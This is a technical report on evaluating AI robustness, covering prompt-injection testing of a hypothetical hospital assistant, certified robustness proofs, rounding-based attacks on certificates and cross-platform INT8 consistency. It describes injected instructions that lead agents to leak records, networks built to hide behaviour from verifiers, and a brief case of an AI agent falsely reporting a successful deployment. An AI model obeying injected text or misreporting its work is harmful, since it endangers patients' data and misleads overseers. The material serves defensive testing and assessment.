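The formula can warn of the risk from repeated attempts, but that risk still has to be measured because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. One likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks never work in half of the scenarios and work 2% of the time in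 the rest, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios.

The tester should therefore report both figures. A report on the hospital's assistant might read: "Two experienced testers, who knew the assistant's instructions and safeguards, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. They succeeded in 1.2% of attempts, and at least once in 14 of the scenarios." The tester should make at least as many attempts in each scenario as a real attacker could make before someone noticed.

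The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition, participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Any success that a participant didn't submit counted as a failure.

### How grading changes the result

Small grading errors can greatly distort a low success rate. Suppose attackers never succeed in a scenario, but the grader wrongly counts 0.5% of failed attempts as successes. After 200 attempts, the report has a 63% chance of listing the scenario as broken. Wrongly counting successes as failures hides real weaknesses, especially when an attack works only once or twice.

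Where possible, a program should check what happened, for example whether the email left the server. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks for harmful actions. They also had a language model score the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it concealed the attack from the user. In most scenarios an attack had to pass both checks, so one that did the damage but left a visible clue counted as a failed attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate of 8.5%. The higher figure is the relevant one for the hospital, because the record has leaked whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards.

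Some outcomes need judgement, such as whether a summary is misleading. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of attacks by users, had five models re-judge every apparent success and required at least four to agree. This removes many false alarms, but it can't find successes that the first grader missed, and the models can make the same mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring. A tester should also have people read a random sample of the apparent failures.

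A test can also measure the wrong system. Gray Swan found that in earlier tests of some Claude models, runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering. Another problem came from a safeguard against misuse, in which Anthropic's newest models hand over requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. When the coding test first included these handovers, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Opus 5's attack success rate in that test rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, probably mostly because of the handovers. The safeguard against dishonest users had made the product more vulnerable to third parties, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

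### Hardening, filtering and limiting

Developers can harden a model by training it to ignore instructions in the material it reads. In Anthropic's July browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. But more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between robustness and scores on a science test, and it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. A deployer usually can't retrain a commercial model, so the hospital would get a hardened model mainly through its choice of supplier.

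Filters inspect incoming text and flag what looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Against the stronger version of Shade, Anthropic's filter cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios, so the filter mainly delayed success. The delay helps if someone is watching for repeated attempts and can stop them. The hospital would also have to measure how many genuine letters the filter blocks, since a lost referral can harm a patient.

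Published defences of both kinds have often failed against adaptive attackers, even where the original tests reported almost no successful attacks.

Ordinary software can enforce limits on what the system may do, whatever the model writes. If the mail server accepts messages from the assistant only to doctors in the hospital's directory, an injected instruction can't make the assistant email records to a stranger. The server-side refund limit that Srivastava describes works the same way. A tester can check such a rule by trying to send forbidden messages directly, without first finding an injection that works. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them.

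Limiting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful and doesn't prevent harm within those permissions. An assistant that is allowed to cancel appointments can cancel the wrong one. The hospital could require staff to approve each cancellation, but the approval screen must show the actual appointment rather than the assistant's description, which a successful injection may falsify.

Developers can combine these defences. Anthropic pairs its filter with a second model that blocks dangerous actions, and argues that an attacker has to defeat both independently. If the filter misses 20% of attacks and the action blocker misses 10%, 2% get through both, provided that attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to get past the blocker. An attacker who designs a text to fool both may succeed much more often.

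In the September browser test, the combination reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% to none in 1,100 attempts. This is encouraging, but the test had only 110 scenarios, and the ten attempts in each aren't independent. If the scenarios were a random sample, the share with a successful attack could be as high as 2.7%, by the earlier calculation for trials without a failure. The attacks also came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against attacks designed to defeat them.

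### What an assessor can accept

An assessor who insists on a complete defence would have to reject every such system. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The AI Act offers limited guidance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act's proxies for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly, although robustness comes closest to the relevant concerns. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk rules. The paper adds that agents widen the gaps in what model suppliers, system builders and deployers know about one another's work, so the hospital's assessor would need evidence from all three.

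Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may expose them. This is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But attackers can practise on one model before attacking another. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model.

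The software developer Simon Willison (2026) acknowledges that training has made injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system in which one could cause irreversible damage. Even 6,000 failed attempts, in his view, provide no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. An assessor can apply this advice by assuming that an injection will eventually succeed and asking what the attacker could then do:

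| Version of the assistant | Worst result of a successful injection | Evidence an assessor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises letters, has no tools, and staff still read each letter | A misleading summary | Attack tests with a moderate success rate |
| Sees one patient's record at a time and emails only listed doctors, after staff approve the exact message | A record goes to the wrong doctor because staff overlooked an error | Proof that the software enforces the limits, plus attack tests that include the approval step |
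| Reads every record and emails any address without approval | Thousands of records leak and nobody can recall them | No attack test would be enough |

Attack tests give a poor estimate of the failure rate in Srivastava's formula for expected loss, because that rate depends on future attackers. Limits on what the system can do reduce both the chance that a failure causes harm and the severity of that harm, and engineers can check those limits by ordinary methods. Attack tests are still needed for whatever the limits permit.

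The assessor also has to check that the evidence covers the version in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, about ten weeks after the system card with the figures above. If the hospital switches to the new model, its mail-server rule will work as before, but its attack results will be for a model it no longer uses.

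## Proving robustness mathematically

An attack test gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, whereas a proof gives a lower bound. The proof shows that no change within a stated region around an input can alter the model's answer, even if the change comes from an attack nobody has invented yet. Researchers call such a proof for one input a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

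### Bounds on a very small network

Verifiers, the programs that search for these proofs, usually work with a margin, which is the score of the chosen label minus the score of a rival. While the margin stays positive, the rival can't win. Suppose a network with two inputs and one neuron has this margin:

m = 2 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input (1, 0.4), the margin is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.

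If an attacker may change each input by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their difference is then between 0.4 and 0.8, so the margin is between 0.3 and 1.1. Because the margin is always positive, no permitted change can alter the label, which proves robustness for this input. This method is called interval bound propagation. In a larger network, the verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for every number, layer by layer.

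If the attacker may change each input by 0.2, the lower limit of the margin falls to −0.1. The input (0.8, 0.6) has exactly this margin, so the network fails there. The label cannot change if each input changes by less than 0.175.

A verifier can also bound how fast the margin changes. Suppose moving the input by a distance r never changes the margin by more than L · r, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. A margin of m then guarantees the label up to a distance of m/L. In the small network, L is 2√2 (about 2.83), so the label cannot change within a straight-line distance of about 0.25. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, computes the constants once per model and then checks each input in milliseconds. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. But one constant has to hold for all inputs, so it often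 overstates the model's sensitivity near a particular input.

### When the bounds are too loose

Interval bounds can also fail to prove a true claim, because they treat numbers inside the network as if they varied independently. Suppose another network has one input x between −1 and 1, and a margin of 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Each ReLU term can reach 1, so interval bounds give a lower limit of −0.5. But one of the terms is always 0, so the margin never falls below 0.5.

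Splitting the range at zero solves this. If x is zero or less, the first ReLU term is zero and the margin is at least 0.5. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and the margin is again at least 0.5. These two cases cover the whole range, so the property is proved.

This method is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof for every piece, finds an input that breaks the property (a counterexample), or runs out of time. It can split the range of an input, or consider separately the cases where a neuron's ReLU outputs zero and where it passes its value on unchanged. Thirty undecided neurons allow more than a billion combinations of these cases. The leading verifiers therefore use tighter bounds than plain intervals, so they need fewer splits.

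A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, while branch and bound can be both sound and complete if it has enough time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an attack search can count as complete but unsound. A search that declares a model robust whenever it finds no failure will never reject a robust model, but it may accept a fragile one. Soundness matters more to an assessor, because an unsound verifier can issue false certificates, while an incomplete one only withholds some valid ones.

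### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, and doesn't require the verifier to look inside the network. To classify an image, g adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and outputs the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing g's label. If f gives the leading label to noisy copies with probability at least pA, and any other label with probability at most pB, the label is safe for every change whose straight-line (Euclidean) size is below

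R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The formula works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would have the largest drop in the leading label's probability. For that f, a change of size 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75%, and a change of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another label can replace the leading one. They also proved that the two probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

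The guarantee is statistical, because nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. The tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit. If f gives all 1,000 copies in a sample the same label, pA is above 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If the sample is 100,000 copies and they all get the same label, R rises only to 1.91.

*LipNeXt* criticises smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. It also argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses. That standard seems too strict for the X-ray company, whose claim has only 95% confidence anyway. Still, if each of 299 certificates had an independent 0.1% chance of being false, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was. Smoothing is getting faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified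 Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast as the standard method.

A company that relies on smoothing has to deploy g, since the certificates don't apply to f. However, g is slower and less accurate than f. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, the classifier with the least noise was right on 67% of unaltered photographs and had certificates at radius 0.5 for 49%. The classifier with four times as much noise was right on 44% and had certificates at radius 3 for 12%.

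These radii are smaller than they sound. At a radius of 1, an attacker can change one of an image's numbers from its minimum to its maximum. But an ImageNet picture has 150,528 such numbers, and if the attacker spreads the change evenly, each can move by only about two-thirds of a brightness step. The usual ImageNet attack test allows each number to move by up to 4 steps, for a total Euclidean change of up to 6.1. A certificate at radius 3 therefore covers only part of what that test allows.

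### The 2026 verification competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen verifiers and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks include simple layered ones, image classifiers and small vision transformers, and their listed sizes range from 275 parameters to 138 million. Some of the networks choose manoeuvres to prevent aircraft collisions, while others detect malware or help to run power grids. Even the largest is far smaller than a large language model, so these results don't prove anything about a system like the hospital's letter-reading assistant.

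The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A deliberately simple program called SuperSimple, meant partly to show what non-experts can achieve, solved 1,551.

Success varied greatly between sets of problems. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results:

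| Problems | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The ImageNet classifier is by far the largest network, but some of its problems are easier because they let the attacker change only one pixel. The transformers are small, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the people who set their problems had removed the easy ones. No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign properties.

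The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. It received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But according to the problem set's description, the set may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. A buyer should ask which verifier produced a certificate and whether a second verifier gave the same result. The organisers want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

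When verification succeeds, it can measure robustness much more precisely than attacks alone. For one of the competition's CIFAR-10 classifiers, the verifier proved that 35.5% of 10,000 test images would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 8 brightness steps. It ran out of time on another 1.3%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. However, developers had trained this classifier to be easy to verify, and it was right on only 57% of unaltered images. The record holder on the public leaderboard gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75% under attack, though the 75% is only an upper bound. A buyer may therefore have to choose between a classifier with proven robustness and a more accurate one without such proof.

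The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted region, and both answers could count as correct.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the region. The organisers ran it in one fixed software environment, with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on the processor of the machine type the team had chosen. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample could overturn another verifier's proof. If it did so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the team still got its points but the other proof stood. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline case could come out differently on another system. Fixing the software makes the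 verdict repeatable, but it doesn't show how the network would behave on a customer's device.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real chips round. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a certificate false even when nobody has tampered with the network. They dimmed 64 images that a complete verifier had certified until each one only just kept its certificate. They then searched each certified region for an image that the running network would classify differently.

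They tried this with five implementations of the same layer operation on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip, which made 320 cases, and succeeded in 82. The fastest implementation, which also rounds least accurately, accounted for 32 of these. However, the images were at the very edge of what the verifier would certify, so ordinary images shouldn't be expected to fail at the same rate.

Murray's experiments suggest that honestly trained networks are fairly safe from this problem. He tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and whose code has been mathematically verified. On three ordinary image classifiers in FP32, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less. At the sizes of change that people normally test, his search found none for any test image.

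Murray got a different result when he assumed that an attacker controlled the weights. He added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a real chip the huge numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered classifier was still right on 98.3% of test images, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. With the same trick on a CIFAR-10 classifier, he refuted 370, or 7.9%.

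Szász and colleagues built networks that behave completely differently on different platforms. 32-bit arithmetic can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, so calculating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit. A neuron that does this calculation can detect the number format and switch on hidden behaviour. One such network recognised 98.11% of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another network used a neuron that detects the order of additions. With the same software on the same graphics chip, it scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

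They then ran eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on their networks. None caught the hidden behaviour that depended on the number format. All of them also missed a network with a particularly well-hidden order detector, although this is weaker evidence because none of the tested platforms triggered it. But they all caught the network that failed on single images, because their bounds happened to include the bad result.

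Szász and colleagues also proved that interval bounds hold for the network as it runs if the platform always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier follows that order and the platform's rounding rules. The bounds may fail if the order is unknown or varies. A provider could meet this condition on a scanner with fixed software, but could hardly do so on a cloud service that constantly regroups requests.

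Researchers have proposed several ways to close the gap:

- Allow for rounding. Murray's own certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error from the margin, and it rejected every false certificate he had found. On the digit classifier, certified accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% if he first measured the model's rounding errors. The method doesn't cover operations that a chip merges or carries out in its own way, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certified nothing.
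- Correct the smoothing procedure. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows how to build models that get false smoothing certificates, and offers a version that prevents this at negligible cost.
- Verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried eight general-purpose code verifiers on 912 problems. The one that solved most got at most 375 right, and it gave at least 25 wrong answers in every configuration.
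- Use whole numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, because integer arithmetic can avoid rounding differences altogether.

The last option could suit the X-ray company's portable scanner, which already runs in INT8. But the company would have to verify the INT8 version as it runs on the scanner, including any steps that still use floating-point numbers. A certificate for the FP32 version in the hospital wouldn't apply, because converting the network to INT8 changes its weights and so the function it computes.

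### Does a certificate make a system secure?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may even harm it. A certificate shows only that the label won't change for nearby inputs, not that the label is right or the input is genuine. If an intruder replaces a patient's X-ray with a healthy person's, the classifier may well return "no pneumothorax" with a strong certificate.

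They also object that certificates, like the usual attack tests, seldom cover rotated or shifted images, and that a certificate based on one measure of a change's size may not rule out attacks under another. Certificates don't normally protect against backdoors or theft of the model. Attackers who can see the certificates gain an advantage, because they learn where searching is pointless. Cullen and colleagues therefore want providers to show certificates only to people they trust. They worry most that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other protection.

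The best reply is that a partial guarantee is still worth having. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but think the way people present certificates makes false confidence likely, which is an argument against vague claims more than against proofs. They also agree that the prediction can't change if the attacker is limited to the certified region. So if a genuine X-ray is correctly flagged and certified, no attack within that region can remove the flag. The objection about fake inputs applies when the hospital receives an image of unknown origin and treats its certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with it.

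Little practical experience is available to settle the argument. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which described attacks on certificates using rounding errors, reported no known deployed system that relied on certified robustness.

The X-ray company could use certificates to strengthen one part of its claim. Its test plan allows a fixed list of attacks to remove at most 8 of 299 flags. If it had valid certificates for at least 291 of the 299 on both platforms, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of flags are vulnerable to any attack within the certified region. That claim would no longer have to be limited to the listed methods or to 1,000 search steps.

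But the certificates would cover only small pixel changes. The company's actual limit is whether a radiologist would still read the image the same way, and nobody has a formula for that a verifier could use. The company would need to state the certified region as a separate claim and keep testing everything outside it with attacks.

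## Checking behaviour on every platform

One part of the X-ray company's claim involves no attacker. The company says that moving the classifier from the hospital's computer to the portable scanner will remove fewer than 1% of its flags. The planned test on 299 X-rays can show whether the scanner meets this limit. If it doesn't, the company has to find out why, because a wrongly resized image needs a different fix from a faulty chip instruction.

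### Why the same model gives different answers

Chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because of rounding. They may also work with different precision even when a program uses the same number format everywhere. In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) ran AlphaFold 3 on six platforms. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. When the program multiplied FP32 matrices without specifying a precision, Google's TPU chips worked with 8 significant bits, Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) with 11, and an Intel processor with 24. Compiling the same program again can change the results even on one chip, because some compilers time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest.

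Models that use 8-bit integers (INT8) can also give different results on different chips. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total isn't too large for the chip to hold. But each layer then multiplies the total by scale factors and rounds the result before passing it on. If the scaled total is 2.5, a chip that rounds halves to the nearest even number passes on 2, while one that rounds them away from zero passes on 3. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) traced the differences between two INT8 routines to this scaling and rounding, and Chen's *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) builds on that study. Each routine always reproduced its own output, but the two never generated the same text from the same language model on the same GPU.

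Chip manufacturers handle rounding differently. Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026), in *MLVC*, ran a single INT8 layer with identical weights, scales and inputs on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm hardware. No two GPUs or neural processing units (NPUs, chips built to run neural networks) gave identical outputs. In some 16-bit configurations, one widely used runtime cut off the decimals instead of rounding them. Multiplication on the Apple and Intel NPUs didn't fully follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic. Some Apple NPUs imitate INT8 using 16-bit floating-point numbers.

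A chip may also lack an operation that the model needs. *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026) tested twelve image models on three specialised chips for small devices. Four models failed to compile or run on the first chip, six on the second and four on the third. Such failures are easy to notice when conversion stops with an error, but some runtimes silently move the missing operation to the device's main processor, which is slower and may calculate it differently.

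Other differences arise before the model starts. Software can store an image as three complete colour layers or keep each pixel's three colour values together. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From PyTorch to the NPU*, found that a model using the first arrangement produced wrong outputs when passed directly to a Rockchip NPU's converter, because the chip is built for the second. Once the model is in service, the software around it adds more differences through batching, padding and routing.

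### The September 2026 INT8 study

Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured how often such differences change a model's decisions. Shin, of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, ran ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 possible labels, on hardware ranging from small embedded boards to a desktop computer. For all pairs except the last in the table, both machines used the same model file, with the same scale factors. The table shows how many of 1,000 photographs received the same label on both machines:

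| Machines compared | Same INT8 routine? | Same label, FP32 | Same label, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson's main processor and Raspberry Pi 5 | Yes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| i.MX8M Nano board and Raspberry Pi 5 | No | 1,000 | 965 |
| i.MX8M Nano board and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Nvidia Jetson's main processor and its GPU | No | 1,000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel Core i9 | No | 1,000 | 958 |
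| DEEPX NPU and its host processor | No, and different scale factors | Not measured | 939 |

Agreement depended on whether two processors used the same routine for integer arithmetic, and the similarity of the hardware made little difference. The main processor and GPU of a single Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles, disagreed as often as a desktop processor and a tiny embedded board. However, only one pair shared a routine, so the perfect agreement in INT8 rests on a single comparison.

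The FP32 result is also limited because Shin compared only labels, and the scores behind them may still have differed slightly. If the photographs were a random sample, agreement on all 1,000 would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of labels change, but not that none do.

The Jetson's two processors agreed on 961 photographs and disagreed on 39, a rate of 3.9%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval for this rate:

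(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.039, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the interval is about 2.9% to 5.3%, so the developer can expect roughly 29 to 53 changed labels per thousand similar photographs.

Overall accuracy hides these changes, as it did in the drone experiment. Shin reports an INT8 accuracy of 76.2% on the GPU and 75.0% on the main processor, so moving to the GPU looks like a slight improvement. The two accuracies would even be equal if only the GPU were right on 15 of the 39 photographs, only the main processor were right on another 15, and both were wrong in different ways on the remaining 9.

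If the scanner's chip removed 3.9% of flags, the chance of it keeping all 299 would be only about 7 in a million. But Shin's rate can't be used to predict what will happen to X-rays. With 1,000 labels, a photograph can easily score almost equally for two breeds of dog, whereas the X-ray classifier has one cut-off, and some changes would add flags instead of removing them. The company also moves from FP32 to INT8, which introduces quantization errors. In Shin's INT8 comparisons, both machines shared those errors.

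Shin found a much worse failure when moving an already quantized model to Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU. The system discarded the scale factors in the file, and the model's accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. The model still compiled and ran without an error, so a company that checked only whether it ran could have shipped the broken version. Quantizing the original model with Qualcomm's own tool restored accuracy to 0.735. DEEPX's compiler stopped with an error when given the same kind of file, and DEEPX's own quantization tool then produced a model with an accuracy of 0.766.

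Quantizing the classifier to INT8 made it about twice as fast on two processors with a special instruction for multiplying and adding small integers, but 1.7 to 1.8 times slower on two without it. Resizing and cropping the photographs differently changed accuracy by 1.07 percentage points, about nine times the 0.12-point effect of quantization in the same experiment.

Shin tested one device of each class, so the results describe those devices and not every Raspberry Pi or Intel processor. The agreement counts come from one classifier and 1,000 photographs. Samples of that size can mislead. In a separate check, Shin found that a 1,000-image subset overstated accuracy by an average of 9.77 points compared with the full set of 50,000. Software versions also differed between machines, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreements, because the pair that agreed perfectly had different versions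 too. The study covers NPUs only from Qualcomm and DEEPX.

### Five accelerators and 100,000 models

Besides rounding differences, some operations on some chips give wrong results. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched for such faults by taking about 4,000 real models apart and joining random pieces into 100,000 new ones. They ran these with random inputs on five accelerators, using Nvidia's as the baseline. About 88,000 ran on all five.

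| Accelerator | Operations with hardware support | Models whose outputs differed from Nvidia's | Models that PyTorch's newer compiler could not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 488 | – | Under 0.1% |
| AMD MI300X | 488 | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 449 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 407 | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Apple M4 Pro | 332 | 14.1% | 2.2% |

The last column covers only the 77,291 models that had given consistent outputs everywhere before compilation. On the Apple and Huawei machines, about 1.1% of these models gave different results once compiled, and the differences were often large. A company that compiles its model for speed therefore has to test the compiled version.

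Wen and colleagues found eleven faulty operations on the Apple machine and thirteen on the Huawei machine. For example, Apple's version of an operation that adds elements around the edge of a data array could corrupt the existing elements when the added edge was very long.

Some platform faults hide other errors from developers. When a calculation fails, a computer normally outputs "not a number", and this marker spreads through later steps until a developer notices it. A common operation on the Apple machine turned the marker into zero, and an operation on the AMD accelerator replaced it with values interpolated from neighbouring data. The AMD accelerator also let about 1,700 models read outside their own data without reporting an error, and their outputs could look correct.

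A difference from the baseline doesn't show which machine is wrong. When a model divided a positive integer by zero, Nvidia's chip returned 4,294,967,295, Apple's returned 0, and AMD's returned the original number plus one. Division by zero has no right answer, so the model should never have done it.

The experiment is most useful as a guide to which operations a tester should check. The 14.1% is not the probability that a working product will fail on a Mac, because random pieces of models with random inputs strain a chip in ways that ordinary products rarely do. The experiment also covered one accelerator from each manufacturer, with 2025 software, and the makers may have fixed some faults since.

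### A procedure for comparing platforms

The X-ray company can compare its two platforms in seven steps:

1. **Freeze a reference version.** Save the model, the image preparation, all software versions and the outputs for a fixed set of inputs. Then rerun and recompile the reference to see how much it varies by itself. In Pazienza's tests, recompiling changed AlphaFold 3's top choice in 7.3% of predictions on one Nvidia GPU but never on the TPUs. A tester who skipped this check could blame another platform for variation that the reference already had.
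2. **List the supported platforms.** For each one, record the chip, compiler, runtime, driver, number format and permitted batch sizes. The company makes no claim about anything that isn't on the list.
3. **Run identical inputs.** Give both models exactly the same numbers first, and then repeat the test from the raw X-rays to include image preparation. Michelson and colleagues used this method with their drone model, feeding saved, already converted text into both machines so that text preparation couldn't cause a difference. Also confirm that the intended chip does the work. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, an AI agent reported that it had deployed a model successfully, but a hardware monitor showed that the NPU had been idle throughout.
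4. **Compare the outputs within a tolerance.** Wen and colleagues treated outputs a and b as equal if |a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|. The fixed part allows for tiny differences near zero, and the other part grows with the size of the output. For b = 2, the permitted difference is 0.0007.
5. **Compare the decisions case by case.** At a score of 50, the same rule permits a difference of 0.0055. A score could therefore drop from 50.002 to 49.998, pass the numerical test and still lose its flag. Count lost flags and new flags separately, since they harm patients in different ways.
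6. **Locate the first operation that differs.** Save the intermediate results on both platforms and compare them in order, starting from the input. The largest final difference may come from a small error that later layers amplified, so look for the point where the difference begins or suddenly grows.
7. **Accept, fix or exclude the platform.** Apply thresholds chosen before the test. After a fix, repeat the comparison from step 3.

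Step 6 is easier if the company runs the INT8 model on the hospital's computer as well as on the scanner. If flags already disappear on the hospital's computer, quantization is the likely cause. If they disappear only on the scanner, the company should look at the scanner's chip, compiler or runtime. It should use other X-rays for this debugging and keep the 299 for the final test.

Changing settings can sometimes fix disagreements between platforms. Pazienza got five accelerators to agree on nearly every AlphaFold 3 prediction by running the main part of the network in FP32 and requesting the highest precision for matrix multiplication. For one pair, a TPU and a GPU, neither change was enough by itself.

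Sometimes the only sensible choice is to exclude a model from the accuracy results. Besides the text-generating models described earlier, Michelson and colleagues tried to move four models that choose directly between listed options onto their robotics board. Three never got as far as answering questions. The fourth did, but its probabilities failed the first check against the original model's. The researchers recorded all four as failed conversions instead of reporting low accuracy.

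Even if a platform passes all seven steps, the company still needs separate mathematical certificates for that platform if it relies on them. Ordinary test inputs may also miss behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the conversion.

### Faults in a running service

Comparisons before release can't reveal a fault that engineers introduce later. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, and three faults in that service overlapped in August 2025.

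The routing error described earlier began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. From 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sharply raised that share. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error affected some users much more than average. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the incident.

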